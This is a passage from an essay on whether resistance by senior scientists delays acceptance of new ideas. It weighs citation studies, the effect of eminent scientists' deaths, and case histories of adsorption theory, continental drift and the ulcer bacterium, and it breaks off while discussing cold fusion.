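Two other bodies of evidence that appear to favour Planck are about what older scientists write, not what they accept. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which covers nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946, reports that younger researchers build on new ideas more often. The teams most likely to try new ideas paired a young first author with an experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually heads the laboratory. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that senior scientists suppress whatever is new.

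The other is a study by Haochuan Cui and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. According to Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026), it covers more than 12 million scientists between 1960 and 2020. As they aged, their papers made more new connections between existing ideas but became less "disruptive". Like Azoulay and Greenblatt, Cui's team measured disruption from citations. For each paper, they counted the later articles that cite it but none of its references (*i*), those that cite both (*j*) and those that cite only its references (*k*). The index is

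D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

The sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) object in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the index measures only changes in what people cite. A paper can score 0.33 on the basis of just three later articles. They also reexamined the study's country data and found that the most "disruptive" countries were Iraq and Nigeria, where 57.5% and 56% of articles had a positive score, against 26.9% in China. Scientists' average career age was between 5.2 and 5.5 years in all three countries, so youth can't explain the gap. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may partly reflect small, poorly funded research systems, or authors who replace international references with local ones.

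This is a strong objection to comparing countries. It is a weaker objection to the finding that individual scientists' scores fall over a career, because most people's citation habits are not tied to moving between countries. But the scores could also fall because people cite differently as they get older. And a scientist who has stopped producing radical ideas may still be willing to accept other people's.

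Cui and colleagues also argued that when the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994, its scientists began citing older literature than British ones did. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was about 0.3 years and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. A difference that small is weak evidence about how long new ideas have to wait.

### After a leading scientist dies

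If powerful opponents hold a field back, it should change when one of them dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this in the life sciences. They chose 12,935 eminent American researchers for their grants, citations, patents or honours, then picked out the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their average age at death was 61, and about two in five died suddenly.

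The team defined a small field around each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. They used software from the National Library of Medicine that finds articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, and ignores who cites or works with whom. This produced 3,076 fields. For comparison, they defined 31,142 fields in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who had not died. They matched these papers to the first group by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age. Before the deaths, the two groups of fields followed similar trends.

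After the star's death, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The 8.6% figure is the same in the working paper and the published article, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 15%. The 5.2% rise in total output was within the margin of error. NIH grants followed the same pattern as papers.

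The gain is small in absolute terms. Scientists who had never worked with the star published an average of about 3.3 papers a year in each field, so an 8.6% gain is about one extra paper per field every three or four years. The average star had about seven such fields, which makes roughly two extra papers a year. Activity was declining in both groups of fields by then, but more slowly where a star had died.

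The extra papers were unusually highly cited. The table shows how the number of papers by non-collaborators changed, grouped by their citation rank among all biomedical papers of the same year.

| Eventual citation rank of the paper | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
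| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The last could be anywhere from about 17% to 61%, but the upward trend is hard to dismiss.

Most of the additional authors were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the field while the star was alive, though they were not necessarily beginners. They worked on the field's central questions but drew on newer work from elsewhere, and the growth came entirely from papers that cited nothing in the field.

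This looks like a field opening up to ideas it had been keeping out, but the evidence is indirect. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel in the last five years of their lives, and only three others had edited a journal, so few could have rejected outsiders' work in person. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist deterred outsiders. In fields whose star had received more NIH money than the median, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 18%, compared with 1% in the others. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the shift to deep learning, similarly argues that resistance often depends on established scientists' position and influence, not just their age.

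The star's collaborators may also have mattered. Among the more eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels. Where more had, outsiders' papers fell by an estimated 7%, though a rise of up to 11% would also fit the data. Close-knit fields seemed to gain less than loose ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Unlike the deaths, these features were not accidents, so fields with well-connected insiders may have differed in other ways too.

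One possible explanation involves no hostility. Someone choosing a problem will avoid one that a large, well-funded laboratory is likely to solve first. When the head of that laboratory dies, the problem becomes worth attempting, even if that person would have welcomed newcomers. The study can't distinguish this explanation from fear of a powerful critic.

Two further results count against the view that the study by Azoulay and colleagues vindicates Planck. Planck was describing old opponents, but most of the effect came from star scientists who died relatively young, and the deaths of older ones made little difference. He was also describing new truths that overturn old ones, but the newcomers' papers did not radically upset the field, as measured by a version of the disruption index. This second result is weak because the index is a questionable measure, as Larrègue and Gingras argue, but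 the study contains no direct evidence that beliefs were overturned.

The newcomers did not publish more in total, but moved effort from other fields. In the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars "hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". In the published article, they declined to draw policy conclusions, because a leader's control may help a young field and the hope of gaining it may encourage people to take risks. The more cautious version is better supported. The study is good evidence that eminent scientists affect who enters a field, but it doesn't measure how long any idea waited.

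### Papers that waited for readers

Citations show when other scientists began to use a paper, so they can measure a wait directly. In a 2017 paper in *Research Policy*, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to journals that were far apart. Only about 11% of the papers made any new combination.

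The most novel papers were more likely than ordinary ones to be among the most-cited 1% of their field when the team counted citations over fifteen years, but less likely when it counted only the first three. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, which is at odds with the preference for novelty that Teplitskiy and colleagues found at *Cell* and other journals. The two teams defined novelty differently, and Teplitskiy's could not trace many of the rejected papers.

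This delay lasts years rather than decades, and rejection may not be the main cause. The extra citations came from other fields, where researchers take time to come across papers in journals they don't read. Researchers in the papers' own fields cited them no more than usual. The lower impact factors could mean that leading journals had turned the papers down, or that papers spanning two subjects didn't suit the main journals of either.

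Some papers wait much longer. Bibliometricians call them "sleeping beauties", and earlier counts used arbitrary cutoffs for how long a paper must sleep. In 2015, Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara, Filippo Radicchi and Alessandro Flammini replaced the cutoffs with a single score in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, they subtracted the actual number of citations *c* from the line's value and divided the difference by *c* (or by 1, if *c* was zero). The score is the sum of these yearly results.

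On this measure of delayed recognition, a paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero, while one with no citations for 19 years and 100 in year 20 scores 950. Ke and colleagues applied the measure to 22 million papers and found a continuous range from quick to very late recognition, with no clear break between sleeping beauties and other papers. Many of the extreme cases became important in a discipline other than their own.

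The score is not a length of time, however. If the paper in the example had peaked at 10 citations instead of 100, it would have waited just as long but scored only 95. The measure also says nothing about why a paper waited, and the famous examples suggest that hostility was often not the reason:

- William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 method for making graphite oxide became heavily cited around 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and chemists wanted a way to produce it. Nobody had been wrong to ignore it before.
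- Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with many variables, took off a century later. Statisticians had been using the method for decades by then, so the late citations don't mark late acceptance.
- The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete became heavily cited in the 1990s. Most physicists now think its conclusion was wrong.

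### Rejection or missing evidence

We can blame a delay on the field's rejection of an idea if the evidence at the time was good enough to convince a fair and well-informed reader. Without that evidence, even perfectly open-minded scientists would have had to wait, and the most they could have done was look for it.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date, as the acceptance of moving continents shows. The theory's supporters met fierce opposition in the 1920s, and most earth scientists accepted it only around 1970, about half a century after its first serious statement. But the physicist James Trefil counts from the mid-1960s, when data on the ocean floor began to arrive, and geologists changed their minds less than five years after that. Under the simple model above, only about a seventh of the field would have retired or died in that time, so most of the converts must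 have been persuaded. Trefil adds that the theory they accepted was not the one their predecessors had rejected, which contained errors and had no adequate mechanism.

A field can also cause the shortage of evidence. If scientists dismiss an idea, few will spend money on testing it, and the lack of tests becomes a reason to keep dismissing it. In that case, the quick conversion at the end doesn't prove that the earlier rejection was harmless. To judge the harm, we would have to know whether anyone had proposed the decisive test, what it would have cost and who refused to pay for it. We can't learn that from citations and ages, but we sometimes can from the history of a single idea.

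This evidence doesn't give an average delay, because the figures measure different things from different starting points. Planck's own thesis took about ten years to be accepted, most British scientists accepted evolution within ten, and very novel papers are slow to collect citations for a few years. People have also noticed these cases because the ideas eventually succeeded, which biases any average downwards. Suppose scientists propose ten correct ideas in the same year, and five are accepted after 5 years and five after 60. A historian looking back after 30 years will find only the first five and calculate an average delay of 5 years, when the true average is 32.5.

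## Three correct ideas that were resisted

Michael Polanyi's theory of adsorption, Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift and the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers all met strong opposition, and all turned out to be largely right. The three cases differ in how much of the delay in acceptance the opposition caused, though people cite them all, along with Ignaz Semmelweis's campaign for handwashing and Dan Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals, as proof that scientists shout down their best ideas.

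### Adsorption

Adsorption is the sticking of gas molecules to a solid surface, as when the charcoal in a gas mask takes up poison gas. Polanyi, a young Hungarian doctor who taught himself much of his chemistry, published a theory of it in 1914 and developed it during the First World War. He supposed that a surface's pull on a gas molecule depends only on the distance between them, whatever other molecules are present. This pull compresses the gas near the surface and may condense it into a film several molecules thick. Polanyi couldn't say what the attractive force was, and he gave no equation for how much gas a surface would hold at a given pressure.

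Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric in the United States, began publishing a rival theory in 1916. In his account, molecules keep landing on the surface and leaving it, and a molecule can stick only to a bare spot. If θ is the share of the surface that is covered and P is the pressure, molecules stick at a rate proportional to P(1 − θ) and leave at a rate proportional to θ. When the two rates balance,

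θ = αP / (1 + αP),

where α is a constant for that gas and surface at that temperature. Half the surface is covered when αP is 1, and 90% when αP is 9, but there is never more than one full layer. The theories therefore disagree most at high pressure, where Polanyi's film can go on thickening.

In 1921, Polanyi presented his theory at a Berlin seminar run by the Nobel laureate Fritz Haber, who had invited Albert Einstein. Both men rejected it. The historian Palló considers their objections reasonable (*Polányi kontra Einstein*, 2010). Physicists then believed that only electrical forces held molecules together. These forces seemed too weak to hold several layers of molecules on a surface, and the first layer should have shielded the others from it. Polanyi had also ignored Langmuir's theory, which agreed with the new physics and was supported by experiments. He later said he survived the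 seminar professionally "only by the skin of my teeth" (quoted in Friedrich, *Michael Polanyi*, 2016).

Neither Haber nor Einstein did research on gas adsorption, but some of the chemists in the room did. One of them, Hermann Mark, recalled that his group was quite satisfied with Polanyi's theory because they often reasoned the same way. Friedrich, however, writes that the experts there all opposed it. If Mark remembered correctly, two eminent generalists overruled the people who knew the measurements best. In the endocrine grant competition, by contrast, the evaluators closest to a topic were the harshest.

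Despite the rejection, Haber valued Polanyi's work on crystals and hired him in 1923 to run a department. Polanyi and a colleague built an apparatus to measure adsorption precisely, but the results were not clear-cut, and other chemists published papers supporting Langmuir.

In 1930, the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate that even neutral atoms, such as those of the noble gases, attract one another weakly. Nearby molecules do not weaken this attraction, so the first layer doesn't shield the next, and the attraction reaches far enough to hold more than one layer. Polanyi and London together published this explanation in support of Polanyi's theory that year, 16 years after his first paper.

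Polanyi thought he had won, but by then most leading scientists had lost interest in the question. Langmuir received the 1932 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and in his lecture he argued against thick films without mentioning Polanyi. "My theory is absolutely right but not accepted," Polanyi complained, adding that Langmuir's was wrong but famous. This was unfair to Langmuir, whose theory chemists now favour for many cases in which gas forms stronger chemical bonds with a surface. They favour Polanyi's for many cases in which the gas clings weakly. In 1921 both sides had assumed that one theory had to cover every case.

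### Polanyi's defence of his critics

Polanyi became a philosopher, and in 1963 he told this story in *Science* in an article called "The Potential Theory of Adsorption". He thought scientists could not have avoided the mistake, because researchers need a shared picture of how nature works and have to presume that evidence against it is faulty, even when they can't find the fault. Jones reproduces the article's closing passage in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*. In it, Polanyi writes that science needs an orthodoxy that "can permit only a limited degree of dissent", and that dissenters run grave risks. He did not want to change this balance, but he wanted scientists to admit that it existed. He criticised Bertrand Russell for writing that science had replaced authority with observation and inference. Polanyi thought the authority of scientific opinion was indispensable but also "an unceasing menace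 to scientific progress".

A year earlier, *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) had described a case in which the presumption worked. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, the son of the physicist in Barber's anecdote, reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could transfer up to a hundred electron volts of energy to it, about twenty times what two hydrogen atoms release when they combine. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing by dismissing it.

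Polanyi had suffered from the discipline he was defending, so his testimony deserves more weight than that of someone who had only enforced it. But he had also recovered from his rejection and become a well-known professor. A scientist whose career had ended in that seminar would probably have written a different article, and *Science* would probably not have printed it.

His examples show that some presumption against strange results is useful, but not that the existing presumption was the right strength. That depends on how many good ideas it leads people to reject, which we can't estimate from one good idea that was rejected and one bad result that was ignored.

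Polanyi said he would never have thought of his theory, let alone defended it, if he had known more about the physics of the time. He also said that the University of Budapest accepted it as a doctoral thesis in 1917 because the professor of theoretical physics there was ignorant. Budapest judged the theory independently of Berlin, and its scientists made different mistakes because they still thought in terms of nineteenth-century thermodynamics. The episode therefore supports having several communities with different orthodoxies at least as well as it supports having a strict orthodoxy.

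Polanyi also rejected Russell's suggestion that scientists claim only probability, because he thought a claim of probability goes beyond the evidence just as a claim of certainty does. Even if he was right, the difference between probability and certainty matters when deciding what to examine. Unlike a physicist who thought the question closed, one who gave thick films a 5% chance in 1921 had a reason to encourage more measurements, which a few chemists with the right apparatus could make.

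The argument also doesn't explain why dissenters have to run grave risks. Haber rejected Polanyi's theory but still hired him, which upheld the standard while sparing Polanyi most of the penalty. Polanyi's colleagues in Manchester may have treated him less well. Palló quotes the economist Paul Craig Roberts, who knew Polanyi in Polanyi's old age and recalled him saying that they would not let him teach the theory.

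### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Mapmakers had noticed the fit of the coastlines since the seventeenth century, and nineteenth-century scientists had found similar fossils and rocks on continents far apart, according to the historian Oreskes in *Continental Drift*. Wegener added evidence from an ice age about 280 million years ago. Its traces are scattered over almost half the Earth, including the hottest deserts, but they cluster around the South Pole on his map of the joined continents. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* notes that this impressed even his critics.

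The existing theories also had problems. Geologists had explained mountains as wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking Earth, but physicists then found that radioactive rocks produce heat, which cast doubt on the cooling. Geologists had explained fossils shared between continents by land bridges that later sank into the ocean, but continental rock is lighter than the rock it floats on, so a large bridge should not sink. In *Plate tectonics*, Oreskes (2011) quotes the geologist Reginald Daly complaining in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building", and concludes that geology was ready for a new theory.

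Wegener's critics had good objections, and the best known is that he had no adequate mechanism. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak to drive continents through the rigid ocean floor. Jeffreys was right that the forces were too weak and that continents don't plough through the ocean floor. In the modern theory, the floor and the continents move together as parts of the same plates.

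Trefil adds that critics doubted Wegener's data. They had reason to, because he relied on surveys that implied Greenland was moving metres a year, when the true rate is a few centimetres.

Another objection was that similar theories had failed before. In a 1922 review, the American seismologist Harry Fielding Reid listed earlier attempts to deduce the features of the Earth from a single hypothesis, including one based on pentagons and another on a tetrahedron. Since "they have all failed", he expected Wegener's to fail too. This was a fair reason to doubt Wegener's theory at first, but it did not explain the ice-age deposits.

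The lack of a mechanism can't explain why American geologists were so much more hostile to continental drift than Europeans, who had the same facts and also lacked a mechanism. The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) quotes William Scott, a Princeton geologist, calling the theory "Utter damned rot" in 1923, and reports that most European critics were more reserved. *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) likewise describes American earth scientists as united against a theory that their European colleagues received much better.

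Oreskes argues that Americans resisted drift because it conflicted with their ideas about method. *The shifting fortunes of drift*, a Times Higher Education review, reports her argument that accepting drift would have meant giving up their deepest beliefs and ways of working. Reid's review fits this explanation, because he insisted that scientists should reason from observations back to causes instead of starting with a guess at the cause. The history of the mechanism also supports her. By about 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust carry the continents, which is close to the modern view, and most Americans remained opposed. But nobody could then test for such currents, so a critic could reasonably say that Holmes had offered only a possibility. Frankel (2012), in *The continental drift controversy*, says the dispute over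 mechanism lasted until 1951.

Others think Oreskes makes too much of method. The geologist Milsom objects that she ignores the quality of the data and how few geologists worked at sea just after the Second World War. Most worked on the continents, where the evidence was much more complicated. *Styles of Thought* (Pellegrini, 2019) surveys historians' explanations for the resistance, which range from the difficulty of testing the theory to American chauvinism.

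These accounts are compatible, because a theory can face serious objections and also offend people. One way to separate the two is to ask what the objections justified. Many historians say a 1926 symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists turned Americans against Wegener. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this because Americans had already discussed drift extensively, and argues that the papers against him were too weak to rule out every form of continental movement. The objections justified doubting Wegener's version, leaving the general idea open and looking for better tests, but calling drift rot discouraged all three.

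The better test came from the sea floor. Molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, and as it cools it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which occasionally reverses. If the floor spreads outwards from a ridge, there should be matching stripes of normal and reversed rock on each side. The geologists Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews published this prediction in 1963. The positions of the stripes could also be calculated. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago, so a floor moving away from the ridge at 2 centimetres a year should change polarity about 16 kilometres out. By 1966 ships had recorded clear, symmetrical stripes, and within a few years most earth scientists had accepted that continents move.

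That was more than fifty years after Wegener's proposal, but his opponents did not cause all of the delay. The surveys depended on magnetic instruments that navies had developed to hunt submarines, so no geologist could have run them in 1926. The strongest evidence that resistance wasted time comes from the 1950s. British physicists studying the magnetism of old rocks on land found that Europe and North America gave different histories of the pole's position, and that these histories agreed much better if the Atlantic had once been closed, but most geologists remained unconvinced for another decade.

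So hostility may have delayed acceptance by about ten years, with the rest of the delay due to missing evidence. That estimate could be too low if contempt also kept people from looking for evidence, and Messeri's study suggests that younger geologists had reason to avoid the subject. But the technology and money came from navies, which did not care what geologists thought of Wegener. A few opponents never changed their minds, including Jeffreys, who died in 1989.

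### The ulcer bacterium

The third history has the most dramatic popular version. *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth* (Weintraub, 2010) describes a medical elite that was wrong about ulcers and did not want to hear otherwise. *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* (Kao, 2000) calls the discovery "widely ridiculed" and reports that Marshall swallowed the bacteria and documented the ulcers that followed. He actually developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, not an ulcer. The difference matters because the objectors' main question was whether the bacterium caused ulcers.

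Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors investigated two explanations of ulcers, acid and bacteria. Acid had once been the unconventional idea, and most scientists at first doubted that the stomach contained any, according to Absolutely Maybe's *Pylori Story #1*. In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a large study that found no bacteria living in the stomach. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, argue that the study was less rigorous than its influence suggests, and that the bacterial explanation still deserved pursuit. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already mostly abandoned the bacterial explanation.

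Whichever account is right, for about 25 years almost nobody looked. That is longer than Marshall's whole struggle, and it happened without anyone being ridiculed.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples from patients with gastritis. Barry Marshall joined him in 1981. They reported their findings in *The Lancet* in 1983 and published a fuller paper there in 1984. Every patient they examined who had an ulcer of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, carried the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

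This was strong evidence of a connection, but it did not establish the cause, because the bacteria might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. Critics suggested that the bacteria were contaminants or harmless residents. According to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, Marshall drank his culture in July 1984. The result was evidence that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach, but he was only one person and did not develop an ulcer.

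Marshall did face hostility. Organisers turned down his first attempt to present the work. At a meeting in Brussels, many gastroenterologists scoffed and called the theory preposterous, according to *Delayed Gratification*. But microbiologists at the same meeting started projects to look for the bacterium. They had no stake in the acid theory, which fits the career explanation of hostility. They also had no settled belief that the stomach was sterile, so they may simply have found the claim less implausible. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall had come across as "a zealot", and Marshall called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

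The time needed to test the idea explains the dates better than ostracism does. Proving that the bacterium caused ulcers meant killing it and checking whether the ulcers came back, which takes at least a year of follow-up. Doctors first needed a treatment that killed it reliably. In 1988 Marshall and his colleagues published a trial of 100 patients in *The Lancet*. Within a year, 84% of healed ulcers came back where the bacterium persisted, compared with 21% where it was gone. Even their best combination of drugs cleared it in only 70% of patients. They had also compared patients by whether the bacterium was gone, not just by randomly assigned treatment, so the two groups might have differed in other ways.

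In 1993, an Austrian team published a cleaner trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Ulcers returned in 8% of patients who received antibiotics and 86% of those who did not. In February 1994, an NIH panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with *Helicobacter pylori*.

Official guidance came 11 years after the first report and one year after the cleanest trial. In a 2004 *Skeptical Inquirer* article subtitled "H. pylori and the Making of a Myth", the American physician Kimball Atwood argued that the profession had been properly sceptical and had accepted the theory about as fast as the evidence allowed. The dates support him, but they don't refute Marshall, who wrote that journals rejected most of his work and that people dismissed his results because they "simply could not be true". Some gastroenterologists behaved badly, and the field still moved fairly quickly.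 Their behaviour could have delayed acceptance only between 1984 and the first good trials, probably by a few years at most.

John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, fared much worse. He began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, but journals would not publish his account, and the Greek authorities fined him. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* tells his story and discusses how far doctors should rely on plausibility. Lykoudis had no controlled trials, so outsiders had little reason to prefer his remedy to the many others that doctors have sworn by. But someone could have run a trial in the 1960s, and nobody did. He died in 1980, before Marshall and Warren published anything.

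### Waiting for evidence and waiting for agreement

The three histories look less alike once we divide each delay at the point where persuasive evidence arrived.

| Idea | First statement | Evidence that persuaded most people | Years until that evidence | Years from then to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick adsorbed films | 1914 | London's calculation, 1930 | 16 | Decades, and only for weak adsorption |
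| Moving continents | 1912 | Sea-floor stripes, 1963 to 1966 | 51 to 54 | About 5 |
| Ulcer bacterium | 1983 | Treatment trials, 1988 to 1993 | 5 to 10 | 1 to 6 |

In two of the three cases, most of the delay came before the evidence appeared. Agreement was slowest on adsorption, where the evidence was a theoretical calculation, the subject had gone out of fashion, and Langmuir's simpler equation already gave chemists much of what they wanted. There is little sign of hostility to the idea after 1930, and indifference was enough to delay agreement.

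The division is partly circular, because we judge which evidence was persuasive by what persuaded people. A fairer audience might have accepted the rock magnetism evidence of the 1950s, which would change the second row to about 45 years and 10 to 15 years. Counting from 1958, when Lykoudis began treating patients, would add 25 years to the delay for the ulcer bacterium.

### Collections of resisted discoveries

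Other authors have collected many more such stories, most persistently the Spanish physicist Juan Miguel Campanario, who extended the work that Barber began in 1961. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) gathers accounts by Nobel laureates of how others received their prize-winning work. Nineteen laureates described scepticism or neglect, and 24 had trouble with editors or referees over their manuscripts.

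Some accounts describe the hostility that critics of science complain about. Two Nobel laureates came into Charles Townes's office and told him to stop the work that led to the maser, saying he was wasting money. The biologist Stanley Prusiner wrote that some researchers were irate when he proposed the prion, an infectious protein, and that the attacks on him in the press became vicious. In 1980 the NIH rejected Mario Capecchi's plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, judging it almost certain to fail. When he applied again in 1984 with evidence that it worked, the reviewers began their response, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

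Many of the other cases are milder than the word "resistance" implies:

- *Nature* returned Hans Krebs's paper on the citric acid cycle in 1937 because it already had enough letters to fill seven or eight weeks. It offered to hold the paper, but he sent it to another journal, which published it within two months.
- A chemistry journal refused Richard Ernst's paper on magnetic resonance twice for lack of originality. Ernst admitted that he had not foreseen how much the method would change the field.
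- Referees turned down a paper by Baruch Blumberg on the hepatitis B virus because researchers had already proposed so many candidate viruses. This was another argument from the base rate, and nearly all the other candidates were presumably wrong.
- *Physical Review Letters* rejected a paper on lasers by John Polanyi, Michael's son, as lacking scientific interest. The *Journal of Chemical Physics* published the identical text in 1961.

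An editor can reject a paper for lack of space, or a referee because they find it unimpressive, without being hostile to unconventional ideas. Some rejections even helped. Macfarlane Burnet's first manuscript on antibodies had too few experiments, and he then gathered more data. Campanario leaves out the rejection of Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect because the referee had found real mistakes in it.

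Campanario says that his sample isn't systematic and that the results do not generalise to all laureates. More than 500 people had won a science Nobel by 2008, so 24 rejected papers is fewer than one for every twenty laureates. But that is a minimum, since the sample leaves out laureates who never wrote about their rejections.

His attempts to measure the rate produced very different results. *Consolation for the Scientist* (1993) reviewed 316 commentaries that scientists had written for *Current Contents* about their own highly cited papers, and only 5.7% mentioned any difficulty in doing or publishing the work. *Rejecting highly cited papers* (Campanario and Acedo, 2007) directly surveyed 815 scientists with highly cited papers. Of the 132 who replied, 85 (64%) reported problems with referees, editors or other scientists.

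Neither figure is reliable. Authors may not mention an old rejection in a short commentary, and those with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about grievances. The true share could be anywhere from about 10%, if nobody who ignored the survey had trouble, to 94%, if they all did. Nearly every scientist has also had some problem with a referee, so the survey figure would mean little unless scientists were asked the same question about ordinary papers.

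In *Disbelief Greeted Classics In Top U.K. Medical Journals*, Dixon reports a higher rate. Four of the six most-cited papers from *The Lancet* and the *British Medical Journal* were met with disbelief, but six papers are too few to establish a rate.

### What winners' stories leave out

A larger collection would have the same weakness as Barber's, because it would also start from ideas that succeeded. Suppose two fields each receive 1,000 unconventional ideas, 10 of them right, and each field initially resists nine of the 10 right ones. The first field also resists 90% of the wrong ideas, so it can't tell good ideas from bad, and only one of the 100 ideas it welcomes is right. The second resists every wrong idea, so the only idea it welcomes is right. Someone who later collects resisted discoveries will find nine in each field and describe both fields the same way.

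In both fields, about 1% of the resisted ideas are right. Pointing out that experts also laughed at Wegener is therefore almost no evidence for a new idea, because they laughed at nearly all the wrong ones too.

Few people write about rejected ideas that were wrong. Garfield's *Refereeing and Peer Review* (1993) quotes a report that peer review had persuaded most authors in one group that their papers were unoriginal or wrong. Such authors have no reason to publish an account of it. Prizes draw attention to rejections of correct ideas. When Peter Ratcliffe shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in medicine, newspapers reported that *Nature* had turned down his paper in 1992. Inquirer News' *Not so fast* quotes the letter, which recommended a more specialised journal. Journals send out thousands of similar letters every year, and few people take an interest in them.

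Some false rejections also go unnoticed because nobody later shows that the idea was correct. We know about Lykoudis because Marshall and Warren later established that bacteria cause ulcers. If they had failed, he would look like any other doctor with an unproven cure. Campanario's collections therefore leave out any correct idea that nobody has yet rediscovered.

Case histories are more useful for explaining how false rejections happen than for estimating how often they do. In the adsorption dispute, two eminent scientists relied on a general principle that was incomplete. In the drift dispute, critics used a sound objection to one version of an idea as a reason to dismiss all versions. To estimate how often false rejections happen, researchers would have to choose the ideas before knowing how they turned out. Campanario suggests searching the archives of journals that rejected laureates'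 papers, but he doubts that editors would open confidential files, and the sample would still include only scientists who eventually succeeded. A better sample would be every unconventional proposal a journal refused in one year, good or bad, followed for several decades. Siler's team did something similar with medical manuscripts, but for only about ten years. That would have been too short for Wegener's idea, since the study would have ended in 1922.

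## Cold fusion, a fast rejection still in dispute

Later evidence supported Polanyi, Wegener and Marshall, so it is easy to take their side. Later evidence has not done the same for cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse in a simple device near room temperature and give off useful heat. Physicists rejected it within weeks in 1989, and most still reject it. People continue to argue about whether the effect exists and how scientists treated its supporters.

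### From the press conference to the panel's report

On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann, a leading electrochemist, and Stanley Pons held a press conference at the University of Utah. They had passed a current through cells of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One electrode in each cell was palladium, a metal that soaks up deuterium. They said some of the cells gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and that the cause was fusion. Steven Jones of nearby Brigham Young University was about to make a more modest claim of a few neutrons and no heat. Fear that he would publish first was one reason for the press conference.

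The equipment was simple, and other laboratories began trying the experiment within hours. The US Secretary of Energy requested a panel in April, and its report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), estimated that Americans had spent several tens of millions of dollars on such experiments.

Many physicists considered the matter closed by 1 May, when Steven Koonin and Nathan Lewis of Caltech attacked the claims at a meeting of the American Physical Society. Lewis objected that hot spots in the cells could have distorted the heat measurements, that the cells might have been storing chemical energy, and that there were too few control experiments. In *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, their Caltech colleague Goodstein credited them with driving the subject out of mainstream science that day, five weeks after it began.

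Some scientists kept an open mind for longer. In October the physicist Edward Teller told a workshop of advocates and sceptics that he thought success unlikely but favoured more work for the sake of pure science. The workshop's chairmen said that equipment faults and human error could not explain the results, though one chairman, John Appleby, led a group that had reported excess heat.

In its final report, issued in November, the panel found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source or of a nuclear process, and recommended against special funding or research centres. But it was sympathetic to modest support for carefully focused experiments, and it said that some observations were "not yet invalidated". The panel also added a preamble saying that nobody could yet categorically prove or disprove all the claims, after one co-chairman, the Nobel laureate Norman Ramsey, said he would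 resign without it.

### The case against the claim

Two deuterium nuclei repel each other, and they fuse only if they come about 10,000 times closer together than atoms normally are. Palladium holds a great deal of deuterium, but the nuclei inside it are more than twice as far apart as in ordinary deuterium gas. The panel calculated that even a mass of the gas equal to the Sun's would produce only about one fusion a year. To match the reported results, the metal would have had to speed up the reaction by a factor of at least 10⁴⁰.

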